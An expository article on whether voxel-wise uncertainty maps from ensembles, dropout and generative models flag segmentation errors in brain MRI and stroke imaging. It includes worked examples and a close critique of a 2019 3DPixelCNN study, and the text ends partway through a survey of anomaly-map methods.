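# Testing whether voxel-wise uncertainty maps flag errors in brain MRI and stroke imaging

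## What an uncertainty map is and what may be claimed for it

Medical image segmentation means marking which parts of a scan belong to a given structure, such as an organ, a tumour or an area of damaged brain. Neural networks do this quickly and, on average, well. An uncertainty map is a second image, produced with the segmentation and the same shape as the scan. Each voxel (the 3D counterpart of a pixel) holds a number that should rise with the model's uncertainty there. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Uncertainty Estimation and its Application in Medical Imaging*, describe the main clinical hope for these numbers, which is that the system can refer doubtful cases to an expert and let the rest through. This works only if the high values fall on the network's mistakes.

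### One patient, two masks

In an invented but realistic example, a patient has an acute ischaemic stroke, in which a blocked artery has cut off blood to part of the brain. The hospital acquires a diffusion-weighted image (DWI), the type of MRI scan that shows fresh damage of this kind most clearly. A radiologist traces the bright area slice by slice to produce the reference mask, which marks each voxel as damaged or not. A network then produces its own mask from the same scan.

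*ISLA* (Roca, Daouairi and colleagues, 2026) tested stroke segmentation on 590 patients from northern France. The median lesion measured 15.28 millilitres and the voxels were roughly 1 × 1 × 5 mm, so a typical lesion fills about 3,000 voxels. Suppose the network marks 2,800 voxels, of which 2,400 lie inside the radiologist's mask. The other 400 are false positives. The network has also missed 600 voxels that the radiologist marked, and these are false negatives. Suppose 300 of them lie along the faint rim of the main lesion, and the other 300 make up a separate small infarct (an area of dead tissue) that the network did not mark at all.

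The usual score for this is Dice, which is twice the shared volume divided by the sum of both volumes. Here it is 2 × 2,400 / (3,000 + 2,800), or 0.83, on a scale from 0 to 1. That score is respectable, but it doesn't reveal the second infarct. The 1,000 wrong voxels are also only about 0.4% of a 1.3-litre brain.

"Wrong" here means different from the reference mask, which one person drew. The mask is still a sensible standard, because two radiologists who independently traced 28 of the scans in Roca and colleagues' cohort agreed with each other better than any of the tested networks agreed with the reference.

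Supervised learning trains a network only on scans with reference masks. Tracing these masks is slow, so hospitals have far more scans than tracings. Semi-supervised learning uses both traced and untraced scans. Roca and colleagues trained one version of their system on 1,515 traced scans and another on the same scans plus 1,505 untraced ones from the hospitals that supplied the test patients. On the untraced scans, training penalised differences between the network's output and that of a slowly updated copy of the network. The second version did better than the first on four of five measures.

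Both versions are predictive models that take a scan and output the probability of lesion at each voxel. A deep generative model instead learns the probability distribution of the scans themselves, or in effect what brain scans tend to look like. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) describes this as density estimation. It usually needs no tracings, so generative models are attractive where labels are scarce.

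### Getting several answers from one scan

A single run of a network gives one probability per voxel. To make an uncertainty map, researchers usually collect several predictions for the same scan and measure how much they vary at each voxel.

Monte Carlo dropout produces many predictions from a single network. Dropout randomly switches off units or channels during training so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. Monte Carlo dropout continues this after training and passes the same scan through the network many times, with a different random part switched off each time. Wong, Sarikaya and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence is Not Reliability*, ran 20 passes per patient on brain-tumour MRI and gave 10 to 50 as the common range. One of their two networks had been trained with dropout, which the theory behind the method assumes. The other was a ready-made network to which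 they added dropout only at test time, and they interpreted the spread of its predictions more modestly, as the network's sensitivity to losing some of its channels.

A deep ensemble combines the outputs of several networks, each trained separately on the same data from different random starting weights. Five is a typical number, according to Valdenegro-Toro, and requires five training runs instead of one. The networks reach different solutions of similar quality, and where they disagree, the training data did not fully determine the answer. Roca and colleagues use an ensemble of eight networks, which also differ in input resolution, building blocks and training objective. They average the eight outputs to get a better mask, but the same outputs could also be used to produce an uncertainty map.

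### Three formulas and four voxels

Let $p_1, \dots, p_N$ be the lesion probabilities that $N$ passes or ensemble members give at one voxel, and let $\bar{p}$ be their mean. The entropy of a single yes-or-no probability is

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

It is 0 when $p$ is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum, 1 bit, at $p = 0.5$. Three quantities follow from it:

- Predictive entropy: $H(\bar{p})$, the entropy of the average answer.
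- Expected entropy: $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i H(p_i)$, the average of the separate entropies.
- Mutual information: the first minus the second.

Suppose the members of a five-member ensemble give lesion probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 at a voxel on the rim of the patient's main lesion. The mean is 0.6, so the ensemble labels the voxel as lesion. The predictive entropy is $H(0.6)$ = 0.971 bits. The members' entropies are 0.469, 0.722, 0.971, 0.971 and 0.881 bits, which average 0.803. The mutual information is the predictive entropy minus this average, or 0.168 bits.

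The table adds three more voxels to better show how the formulas behave. Voxel A is the one used in the calculation above, and voxel D lies in the small infarct that the network missed.

| Voxel | Five probabilities | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.971 | 0.803 | 0.168 | 0.228 |
| B | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.971 | 0.971 | 0 | 0 |
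| C | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.971 | 0 | 0.971 | 0.490 |
| D | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.141 | 0.141 | 0 | 0 |

A, B and C have the same mean, so they also have the same predictive entropy. But mutual information is zero at B, where every member makes the same uncertain prediction, and close to its maximum at C, where the members make confident but opposing predictions.

The standard deviation across predictions, a simpler and popular measure, is also zero at B. *Segmentation Confidence for Arbitrary CNNs* (2026) treats this as a defect, since probabilities near 0.5 do not suggest certainty, and for its 3D models it averages the standard deviation with a map of expected entropy. Maganti (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, prefers mutual information, which behaves the same way, because it isolates disagreement between passes. Both positions are reasonable, but if the model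 segments B wrongly, the choice of formula alone determines whether the map flags the error.

### The epistemic and aleatoric reading

Most papers link each formula to a cause of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, so more training data would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the data and would remain even with more of the same data. A type of artefact absent from the training scans should produce epistemic uncertainty, and a blurred lesion edge that two radiologists would draw differently should produce aleatoric uncertainty. The usual interpretation is that mutual information measures the epistemic part, expected entropy the aleatoric part and predictive entropy the total. The reasoning is that if somebody knew the right network, only that network's own entropy would remain, and expected entropy estimates it by averaging the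 entropies of the candidate networks.

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, accept the arithmetic but dispute its interpretation. The members are all somewhat wrong, so their average entropy is neither the true ambiguity of the data nor a bound on it. Mutual information also behaves oddly as a measure of ignorance. It would be only about 0.28 bits if the members' probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the usual way to represent knowing nothing, yet voxel C scores more than three times that. In practice, five or ten members are also a coarse sample of all the networks that training might have produced, which degrades the epistemic estimate most.

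The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty does not look much clearer in practice. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation*, Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2026) compared 19 combinations of methods on lung CT, MRI of throat tumours and photographs of the retina. In every combination with an epistemic component, the epistemic part averaged less than a fifth of the aleatoric part, so the "total" map mostly repeated the aleatoric one. Overall, they recommend an ensemble of ordinary segmentation networks, unless the task itself requires a generative model. They also warn against applying the split to a generative model that has no separate epistemic component, because the theory does not justify it. The three formulas can still be useful, but these findings suggest calling them by their mathematical names and leaving the causes of the uncertainty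 open until somebody has tested them.

### Uncertain about what?

All the numbers so far describe uncertainty about whether a voxel belongs to the lesion. A map from a generative model of scans may describe uncertainty about something else. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue that any measure of uncertainty should start from a decision, the unknown quantity it depends on and the loss from getting it wrong. The matching measure is variance when the task is to guess a number under squared-error loss, and entropy when the task is to state probabilities under logarithmic loss. They also insist that a model's uncertainty describes the probabilities it assigns, and that only outside evidence can settle how accurate the model is.

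A radiologist checking a stroke mask is uncertain about each voxel's label, whereas a generative model's map may show uncertainty about the voxel's brightness, either in the image or in the model's reconstruction of it. Such a map could show very well which parts of the image are unusual and still point a reader to the wrong voxels. Suppose the generator has learned only from scans without acute lesions, as in the stroke experiment of Pombo, Gray and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Volumetric Autoregressive generative models for better semisupervised learning*. If the core of a patient's main infarct is far brighter than anything in the training data, the map may well be high there, even though the segmentation network labels the core correctly because bright lesions are easy to segment. If the patient also has a small infarct that is only slightly brighter than normal tissue, the generator's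 outputs may hardly vary there, leaving the map low where the mask is wrong.

So the object of the uncertainty has to come first. Without it, nobody can say which errors the map ought to match.

### False alarms, missed errors and silent failures

In a lesion mask, an error is a voxel where the network's label differs from the reference label. A user applies the uncertainty map by choosing a threshold and flagging every voxel above it. A false alarm is a flagged voxel whose label was correct, and a missed error is an unflagged voxel whose label was wrong. A false positive is an error in the mask, so flagging it is correct and does not count as a false alarm.

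Suppose the threshold flags 1,500 voxels in the stroke patient, and 700 of them are wrong. That makes 800 false alarms and 300 missed errors, so the map has caught 70% of the wrong voxels. Now suppose the 300 missed errors are the small infarct, where every voxel looks like D in the table. The map then flags many voxels at the rim of a lesion that was already visible, but none in the second lesion. Missing the second lesion this way is a silent failure, a wrong prediction in which no wrong voxel exceeds the threshold. The term is useful for whole lesions and whole patients, since for a single voxel it means the same as a missed error.

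Wong and colleagues found something close to this in real data. One of their networks had an error AUROC of about 0.97, meaning that a randomly chosen wrong voxel almost always had a higher uncertainty value than a randomly chosen correct one. Yet in the enhancing tumour, a region that matters for judging response to treatment, the network's average entropy was only 0.054, although its Dice was 0.714. Entropy in that region was as low for patients with badly wrong masks as for patients with good ones.

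### Three claims

Authors make at least three different claims for uncertainty maps, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

The weakest claim is that the map carries information that helps another network. To test it, researchers train that network with and without the map, on the same labelled scans, and compare the results on new patients. Pombo and colleagues' gain in Dice is evidence of this sort. Such a gain does not require the map to be high where errors occur. A map that was high on every lesion voxel, including those the second network would have labelled correctly anyway, would still help that network find lesions. It would help just as much if it were low on all those voxels, since a network can learn to invert it.

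The claim that matters to a reader is that uncertainty is high where a particular network's prediction is wrong. Two networks make different mistakes on the same scan, so the map must be compared with one network's errors, voxel by voxel, on scans not used in training. *AsymFeX* (2026) does this for stroke, with 30 dropout passes per case. It includes only voxels inside the predicted or reference mask, plus a narrow margin, so that the large, easy background does not inflate the result. In all its datasets, average uncertainty was higher at false positives and false negatives than at correct voxels.

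Higher average uncertainty at wrong voxels can hide dangerous errors that the map fails to flag. In *Improving PET/CT-Based Whole-Body Lesion Segmentation Using Prediction Uncertainty-Augmented Models* (2026), mutual-information-style epistemic uncertainty was also higher at wrong voxels, but it detected false positives better than missed lesion tissue. Missed tissue is harder for a reader to catch, because a false positive is at least visible in the mask. *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* (2026) adds that uncertainty tends to concentrate at object boundaries, and that good calibration (predicted probabilities that match observed frequencies) does not guarantee good error detection. A map could therefore do fairly well by highlighting the outline of every mask, which radiologists already know is doubtful.

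The strongest claim is that acting on the map makes patient care safer. That depends on the rule chosen for using the map as well as on the map itself. On images of retinal vessels, Maganti found that the best pairing of map and rule removed about 80% of errors while sending 25% of pixels to a human, and that a poor pairing achieved less than a third of that reduction. Safety also depends on what the human does with those pixels. Evidence for it would have to compare care with and without the map, counting overlooked lesions, treatments wrongly given or withheld, and harm to patients.

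Existing reader studies fall well short of that. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed nine physicians segmentations with and without an uncertainty overlay. With the overlay, average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale, which is an improvement only if the segmentations deserve that trust. Review also took less time. In the five cases of obvious failure, the overlay flagged the wrong regions in 80% of instances.

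In *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to MRI‐based auto‐segmentation*, Rogowski, Svalkvist and colleagues (2025) had four oncologists correct prostate and rectum outlines for 35 patients, first without an uncertainty map and then, at least four weeks later, with one. Three of them worked 14% to 33% faster with the map, though some of that may be due to familiarity, since all four had already corrected the same cases without it. More tellingly, the oncologists edited 50% fewer voxels where the map showed the least uncertainty. This saves effort if the network is right in those places, but the stroke patient's small infarct is in one of them, so a reader might be less likely to correct an error there.

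## The 2019 study that used a generative model's uncertainty on stroke scans

Pombo and colleagues at University College London wanted to use unlabelled scans to help networks learn well from few labelled ones. They were not trying to catch a network's mistakes. They trained a deep generative model without labels, then gave its outputs, including an uncertainty map, to an ordinary predictive network as extra input.

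Generative models of whole 3D scans were still rare in 2019. Two popular kinds had proved hard to use on volumes. Generative adversarial networks often failed to converge or ignored parts of the data, and variational autoencoders relied on independence assumptions that may not hold. Pombo and colleagues instead extended PixelCNN, a model of 2D images, to 3D and called the result 3DPixelCNN.

### Predicting a scan one voxel at a time

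PixelCNN is autoregressive, which means that it puts the pixels in a fixed order and predicts each one from those before it. For a scan $x$ with $n$ voxels,

$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

This is the chain rule of probability, so the formula is exact. The approximation comes from the network that estimates each factor. The scans measured 52 × 64 × 52 voxels, so the product has 173,056 factors.

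An earlier model estimated these factors with a recurrent network, which was slow. PixelCNN uses convolutions, small filters that slide across the image, and masks part of each filter to hide the pixels that come later in the order. The masks also hide some earlier pixels. A masked 3 × 3 filter covers three pixels in the row above and one to the left. Over several layers, the network can reach further right only by also reaching further up, so it never receives information from a pixel one row above and several columns to the right of the current one. The earlier pixels it misses form the blind spot, which is a pyramid in 3D.

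The remedy is to divide the earlier voxels among separate streams of convolutions, called stacks. A 2D image needs two stacks and a volume needs three. For the voxel at row $R$, column $C$ and depth $D$, they work as follows:

- The vertical stack covers every voxel in the rows before $R$.
- The depth stack stays in row $R$ and covers the columns before $C$, at all depths.
- The horizontal stack stays in row $R$ and column $C$ and covers the depths before $D$.

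For the voxel at row 10, column 20 and depth 30, that makes 29,952, 988 and 29 voxels, for a total of 30,969, with every earlier voxel counted once. These are upper limits. The network has only five layers and mostly uses 3 × 3 × 3 filters, so it presumably uses the nearer part of this context. Downsampling inside the network would have widened its view, but Pombo and colleagues left that for future work.

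A gate then combines the stacks. The network adds their outputs together and splits the resulting channels into two halves, $W_1$ and $W_2$, and computes

$$\tanh(W_1) \odot \mathrm{sigmoid}(W_2)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the halves element by element. The first factor runs from −1 to 1 and carries the signal. The second runs from 0 to 1 and sets how much of it passes. In 2D, this gate had already brought PixelCNN up to the reconstruction quality of the slower recurrent model.

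### Twenty passes and two new images

An autoregressive model doesn't produce a measure of its own uncertainty, so Pombo and colleagues added Monte Carlo dropout. They relied on an argument by Gal and Ghahramani that a network with dropout in every layer approximates a Bayesian model called a deep Gaussian process, and that the spread of its outputs then measures uncertainty. Neighbouring values inside a convolutional network are strongly correlated, so switching off single values removes little information. The team therefore used spatial dropout, which switches off whole channels, at a rate of 0.15.

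At test time, the researchers passed each scan through the model 20 times. The mean of the 20 predictions at each voxel gives a reconstruction of the scan, $\mu$, and their standard deviation gives the uncertainty map, $\sigma$.

Pombo and colleagues describe $\sigma$ on a stroke scan as a measure of its distance from the expected distribution of brains without lesions, but $\sigma$ only measures how far the 20 predictions lie from each other. Its formula doesn't compare them with the actual scan. If the masks work as intended, a voxel's brightness doesn't affect the prediction for that voxel, only the predictions for later ones. $\sigma$ could still flag a lesion if the lesion creates an unfamiliar context in which the predictions start to vary. This is plausible but needs to be tested.

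### The scans and their reference masks

The stroke data came from routine care at the team's own clinic and included 1,333 DWI scans with an acute ischaemic lesion and 982 without one, many of which showed older vascular damage. A second dataset held 13,287 grey-matter volumes, which are maps of grey matter computed from ordinary structural MRI, from the London hospital and UK Biobank, a large British research cohort. To save computing time, the team downsampled everything to 3 mm voxels. At this resolution, the small missed infarct in the previous section's example, 300 voxels of 5 cubic millimetres each, would fill only about 55 voxels.

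The stroke generator learned only from the scans without an acute lesion, so its $\sigma$ acts somewhat like a detector of acute damage. The grey-matter generator learned from the whole population, with no comparable definition of normal.

*Generalizable automated ischaemic stroke lesion segmentation with vision transformers* (Foulon, Gray and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 1,333 stroke scans from the same hospital, almost certainly the ones Pombo and colleagues used. It traces the set to earlier work by the group, including *High-dimensional therapeutic inference in the focally damaged human brain* (Xu, Jäger and colleagues, 2017), which Pombo and colleagues also cite as the source of their reference masks. An algorithm drew the first version of each mask, and experts then curated the results by hand.

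That algorithm was itself an anomaly detector. Mah, Jager and colleagues, in *A new method for automated high-dimensional lesion segmentation evaluated in vascular injury*, built it on a statistic called zeta. *Modelling brain development to detect white matter injury in term and preterm*, a study of newborns, shows how zeta works. It measures how far the small patch of image around a voxel lies from the most similar patches at the same place in other people's scans. A map that measures unusualness may therefore agree with these masks partly because the masks were also derived from such a measure. And if the algorithm missed a lesion because it looked ordinary, and the curators overlooked it too, the masks count it as healthy tissue. The manual curation should limit this, but nobody has measured by how much.

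### Finding lesions with a threshold

The team first checked that the model could represent brain scans. On held-out volumes, it scored 0.360 for DWI and 0.105 for grey matter, compared with 0.378 and 0.222 for a Bayesian autoencoder, an earlier model that compresses a scan and rebuilds it. The paper labels these scores log likelihoods but treats lower scores as better, so they must be negative log likelihoods. The model's advantage is large for grey matter but only about 5% for DWI, the modality that matters for stroke.

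They then tried to find lesions with no segmentation network. They applied a simple threshold, based on a volume's average intensity, to three kinds of image and compared the resulting masks with the reference:

| Image under the threshold | Dice |
|---|---|
| Original DWI scan | 14.7% |
| Difference between the scan and the Bayesian autoencoder's reconstruction | 17.3% |
| $\sigma$ from 3DPixelCNN | 23.7% |

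$\sigma$ carries information about where lesions are, and more than raw brightness does under the same rule. Pombo and colleagues seem right to call this early confirmation that the uncertainty of generative models contains useful signal. The result is still poor in absolute terms. A Dice of 23.7% would mean that 76.3% of the thresholded region lay outside the lesion if the two had the same volume. The rule is very crude, and a better threshold might have changed the ranking.

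This is the only experiment in the study that tests $\sigma$ alone. It tests $\sigma$ against lesions and uses no predictive network, so there are no network errors to find.

### Giving the map to a second network

The main experiments gave predictive networks three different inputs: the original scan, the scan with $\mu$ and $\sigma$ as two extra channels, and a set of ten channels from the generator's second-to-last convolutional layer, which hold the generator's internal representation of the scan. A 3D U-Net, a standard segmentation network, marked the stroke lesions. A network from earlier research on brain ageing predicted age and sex from the grey-matter volumes. The team trained each network on data sets of various sizes and ran every experiment over five splits of the data.

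With fewer than 500 training scans, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ together raised the U-Net's Dice by 0.082, a reported relative gain of 25.6%. This implies a baseline Dice of about 0.32 (0.082 / 0.256). The same division gives baselines for most of the other results, but the baselines are approximate because the published figures are averages over several training-set sizes.

| Task and added information | Reported improvement | Implied baseline | Implied result |
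|---|---|---|---|
| Lesions, under 500 scans, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ | 0.082 Dice (25.6%) | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Lesions, all training sizes, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ | 0.056 Dice (15.2%) | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Lesions, all training sizes, internal channels | 0.025 Dice (6.9%) | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Age, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ | 0.30 years (3.98%) | 7.5 years | 7.2 years |
| Age, internal channels | 0.68 years (9.09%) | 7.5 years | 6.8 years |

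For sex classification, accuracy rose by 1.87% with $\mu$ and $\sigma$ and by 3.36% with the internal channels, so the best input included the uncertainty map only for lesions. Pombo and colleagues suggest that this is because the stroke generator was trained without acute lesions, so $\sigma$ is concentrated on the damage, whereas the map is much noisier on brains without obvious abnormalities.

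Adding the Bayesian autoencoder's reconstruction and difference map made performance on every task at least 2% worse, so 3DPixelCNN's gain did not come simply from giving the network two more channels.

Raising the Dice score from 0.32 to 0.40 is a real improvement, but most of the errors remain. If a lesion and its predicted mask each contain 1,000 voxels, a Dice of 0.32 means they share 320, which leaves 680 missed and 680 falsely marked, or 1,360 errors. At 0.40 they share about 400, which leaves about 1,200 errors. The extra channels have therefore removed about 12% of the errors, and a reader would still want to know where the rest are.

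The baseline also looks weak by later standards. Foulon and colleagues trained a plain U-Net on scans from the same hospital, without the usual data augmentation, and reached an average Dice of 0.84. The comparison is imperfect because they had more scans and finer 2 mm voxels. Their reference masks also came partly from earlier networks, and experts kept only 3,563 of the 6,472 candidate scans, which may have removed some hard cases. Still, a map that helps a network with a Dice of 0.32 might add very little to one with a Dice of 0.84. The better network would already segment most big, bright lesions well, so the map would have to help with the faint and small ones.

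### What the study left untested

The study's main omission is that it doesn't compare $\sigma$ with the U-Net's errors, a test that Molchanova, Raina and colleagues (2024), in *structural based uncertainty in deep learning across anatomical scales*, would expect any reliable uncertainty measure to pass. Pombo and colleagues could have made this comparison, since every test scan came with a reference mask, a $\sigma$ map and a U-Net prediction. The idea wasn't new either. *Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Learning for Safer Neuroimage Enhancement* (2019) already lists a study of multiple sclerosis by Nair and colleagues in which filtering out uncertain predictions made lesion detection more accurate. But the comparison was optional for the 2019 stroke study, because that study was about learning from few labels.

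$\sigma$ can be expected to match the U-Net's errors only loosely, because the generator computes it without any input from the U-Net. A U-Net trained on 100 scans and one trained on 1,000 will fail in different places, but $\sigma$ for a given patient is the same for both. It can therefore track only the errors that such networks tend to share, such as those on lesions that are hard for all of them.

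Several other things are missing:

- **The contribution of $\sigma$ itself.** $\mu$ and $\sigma$ always entered the U-Net together. A U-Net can compare the scan with $\mu$ and learn something from the difference, so some of the gain, or conceivably all of it, may belong to the reconstruction. A run with $\mu$ alone and another with $\sigma$ alone would have settled this.
- **Calibration.** The study does not relate $\sigma$ to the probability that a label is wrong, or report whether the U-Net's own probabilities were calibrated.
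- **Referral.** The team did not rank patients or voxels by uncertainty, send the worst to an expert and measure the error among the rest.
- **Another hospital.** All the DWI scans came from one clinic. A different scanner could change $\sigma$ everywhere in the brain, with or without a lesion.

The age and sex results cannot fill these gaps, because each prediction is a single number or label for the whole brain and cannot be checked for errors voxel by voxel.

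The gain was greatest where labels were fewest, as one would expect of any useful extra input, since a U-Net with many labelled scans can learn the same thing from them. The low-label result is therefore also limited evidence about uncertainty. A separate test is needed to show whether the map marks errors better or worse when labels are scarce.

### How a map can improve a mask without marking its errors

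A hypothetical example shows how much the two can differ. A lesion has 1,000 voxels. The network misses 200 of them and marks 100 healthy voxels as lesion, so it gets 300 voxels wrong. The uncertainty map flags 750 of the brain's roughly 48,000 voxels at 3 mm resolution.

| Group of voxels | Number | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion, found by the network | 800 | 560 | 70% |
| Lesion, missed by the network | 200 | 140 | 70% |
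| Healthy, marked as lesion | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Healthy, marked as healthy | about 47,000 | 40 | under 0.1% |

The map is an excellent lesion detector. Of the 750 flagged voxels, 560 + 140 = 700 are lesion, a precision of 93%. It detects errors badly, since only 140 + 10 = 150 of the flagged voxels are wrong, a precision of 20%, and the other 150 errors are not flagged. The map flags 70% of the lesion voxels that the network found and 70% of those it missed, so a flag inside the lesion gives no information about whether the network was right.

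A precision of 20% is far higher than the error rate across the whole brain, where only about 0.6% of voxels are wrong, but nearly all of that advantage comes from flagging the lesion area, where the errors are. Of the 1,100 voxels that are in the lesion, in the network's mask or in both, 27% are wrong. Of the 710 flagged voxels in this region, 150 (21%) are wrong, so a flagged voxel here is slightly less likely to be wrong than an average one. Within the network's mask the map is misleading, since 10 of the 570 flagged voxels are wrong, compared with 90 of the 330 unflagged ones.

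Suppose a second network receives the same map and uses it in the crudest way, keeping the first mask and adding every flagged voxel. This recovers the 140 missed voxels but adds 40 false ones. Dice rises from 0.84 to 0.90, and the number of wrong voxels falls from 300 to 200. A paper could accurately report this improvement even if the map were a poor guide to errors.

The map has become a worse guide to errors. The improved mask has 60 missed voxels, none of them flagged, and 140 false ones, of which 50 are flagged. Only 50 of the map's 750 flagged voxels are therefore errors, a precision of under 7%. This is likely to be a general problem with giving a network a map and then showing the reader the same map. Training tends to remove the errors that the map could reveal, so those that remain are disproportionately ones it could not. Any test of $\sigma$ as a warning would therefore have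 to use the errors of the U-Net that had already received it.

Real maps show some of the same behaviour. *Automatic quality control framework for more reliable integration of machine learning-based image* (2021) examined white-matter hyperintensities, bright patches that are common in ageing brains. In some scans, uncertainty was high at voxels that the network had correctly labelled as lesion. The study also mapped the difference between each scan and a network's reconstruction of it. Although these differences appeared particularly in the lesions, a score computed from them had no significant correlation with segmentation quality, measured by Dice. A score from the uncertainty maps had a moderate correlation of 0.52.

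The $\sigma$ map from 3DPixelCNN could still flag errors well, since faint or unusual lesions may be hard for both the generator and the U-Net. The published gain is consistent with $\sigma$ being either a good or a bad error map.

### What the group did next

No later work from the group appears to have made the missing comparison. Pombo's doctoral thesis, *Deep generative modelling of the imaged human brain*, presents its generative framework as a way to diagnose disease with few or no labels, the same purpose as in 2019. *Unsupervised brain imaging 3D anomaly detection and segmentation with transformers*, by some of the same researchers, continued the approach by using a generative model's likelihoods to pick out people with a diagnosis, but it also didn't check those likelihoods against another network's errors.

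For stroke segmentation, Foulon and colleagues dropped the generator and used scans without lesions more directly, including them in the supervised training and penalising every voxel that the network marked in them. With 6,900 such scans, the average number of false lesion voxels in a lesion-free brain fell from 127 to 3, while Dice on the stroke patients barely changed (0.895 without the extra scans and 0.892 with them). They also examined how the segmentation network's performance varied with the position and shape of the lesion and with artificial noise, but the study includes no uncertainty map. It also used 2,674 scans from a second London hospital, but those had no expert masks, so the team could only confirm that the predicted lesions were distributed across the brain in a similar way.

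The same gap exists outside this group. *Deep learning-based self-supervised detection and localization of magnetic resonance imaging anomalies* trained a detector only on normal images and tested it on pelvic MRI for prostate radiotherapy, where it separated normal from abnormal scans with an area under the curve of 0.97. According to its discussion, the study did not evaluate whether the anomaly scores predicted errors later in the workflow, or whether unflagged scans led to reliable results.

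## What different generative models measure at a voxel

The uncertainty map in the 2019 stroke study comes from the spread of outputs across dropout passes through 3DPixelCNN. There are several other ways to build voxel maps from generative models, and they do not all measure the same quantity. The table lists the main choices for a voxel $i$.

| Map | Number at the voxel | What the number is about |
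|---|---|---|
| Dropout spread | Standard deviation of the outputs over repeated passes | Whatever the network predicts |
| Residual | $\lvert x_i - \hat{x}_i \rvert$, the gap between the scan and a reconstructed healthy version | How far the brightness is from healthy |
| Token likelihood | $-\log p(s_j \mid s_1, \dots, s_{j-1})$ for the image token $s_j$ that covers the voxel | How unusual a small patch is, given other patches |
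| Diffusion spread | Variance over many generated images | The brightness of a predicted image |
| Mask spread | Entropy of the average of many sampled masks | The voxel's label |

Only the spread across sampled masks always measures uncertainty about a voxel's label. The reconstruction residual and the token likelihood measure how abnormal the scan looks, so they are not strictly uncertainties. Researchers usually call a map of either one an anomaly map.

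### Spread across dropout passes

Dropout spread rises when the output depends heavily on which parts of the network are switched off. Training pushes the thinned networks to produce similar outputs on scans like those in the training set, but not on unfamiliar ones. The spread can therefore rise on unfamiliar tissue even if the network's output there is accurate.

*Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Learning for Safer Neuroimage Enhancement* describes networks trained on 16 healthy young adults to sharpen low-resolution diffusion MRI. One test subject had a benign cyst. The spread was high inside the cyst because healthy brains contain few such uniform regions, but the reconstruction error was low because uniform regions are easy to sharpen. The spread also rose on tumours and multiple sclerosis lesions, which were absent from the training data too. Those scans had no high-resolution original,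 so nobody could check whether the sharpened images were wrong there.

The same study suggests why the spread can be low even where the network is wrong. With a dropout rate fixed in advance, the spread stayed about the same regardless of how much training data the network had, probably because the chosen rate largely determines it. The spread shrank with more data only when the network learned its own dropout rates. A segmentation network trained on 50 stroke scans will make more mistakes than one trained on 1,000, but with fixed-rate dropout its map may show no more uncertainty. The 2019 stroke study also used a dropout rate fixed in advance.

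### The residual between a scan and its healthy version

Most generative anomaly maps are residuals, the differences between a patient's scan and a "pseudo-healthy" version of it. *Unsupervised Deep Generative Models for Anomaly Detection in Neuroimaging* (Mahé, Bannier and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 33 studies of brain MRI and CT published between January 2018 and December 2025. In the usual procedure, a model trained only on healthy brains generates the pseudo-healthy version from the patient's scan. This version should keep the patient's anatomy but replace the lesion with normal tissue.

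Eighteen of the 33 studies used autoencoders or variational autoencoders, and four used generative adversarial networks. The other eleven used diffusion models, which add noise to the scan and then remove it step by step, making the image look more like healthy anatomy.

The residual is high wherever the scan and its reconstruction differ, whether the cause is a lesion or a poor reconstruction. *Guided Reconstruction with Conditioned Diffusion Models for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2023) trims the outer edge of the brain from its maps because the model reconstructs sharp edges there badly. *Leveraging healthy population variability in deep learning unsupervised anomaly detection* (2023), a study of brain PET, found that regions with more variation among healthy people are also harder to reconstruct. It therefore divides the residual at each voxel by the standard deviation of healthy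 scans at that voxel. This raised the average correlation with the simulated disease area from 0.441 to 0.487, a modest gain given that the correlations had a standard deviation of about 0.12 across test images.

A lesion can also leave the residual low, because a sufficiently flexible model may copy it into the supposedly healthy image. Mahé and colleagues call this the reconstruction paradox. If the segmentation network has also missed that lesion, the map will not flag the error. Forcing the model to change more of the image is the remedy, but it also alters healthy tissue and produces false alarms.

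Cleaning up the map can remove a lesion that the model found. *Guided Reconstruction* smooths its residuals with a 5 × 5 × 5 median filter, which replaces each value with the median of the 125 values in the surrounding cube. A residual stays high only if at least 63 of those values are high. At the 3 mm resolution of the 2019 study, the small infarct in the running example would fill about 55 voxels, so this filter would erase it even if the reconstruction were perfect. Such smoothing is common, and *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging* (2025), a large benchmark, applied a 3D median filter to every algorithm it tested.

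### The likelihood of each image token

The 2019 group's later work with transformers uses the scan's own probability. Pinaya, Tudosiu and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Brain Anomaly Detection and Segmentation with Transformers*, described the 2D version, which works as follows:

1. An autoencoder compresses a slice into a small grid and replaces each cell with the nearest entry in a learned codebook. The entry's index is a token.
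2. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, reads the tokens in a fixed order. It has learned from healthy brains how probable each token is, given the earlier ones.
3. The method marks every token with a probability below 0.005 as abnormal and replaces it with one sampled from the transformer.
4. The autoencoder turns the corrected grid back into an image, and the residual is the difference between this "healed" image and the scan.
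5. The method keeps the residual only where it replaced a token, so blurry reconstruction elsewhere does not count.

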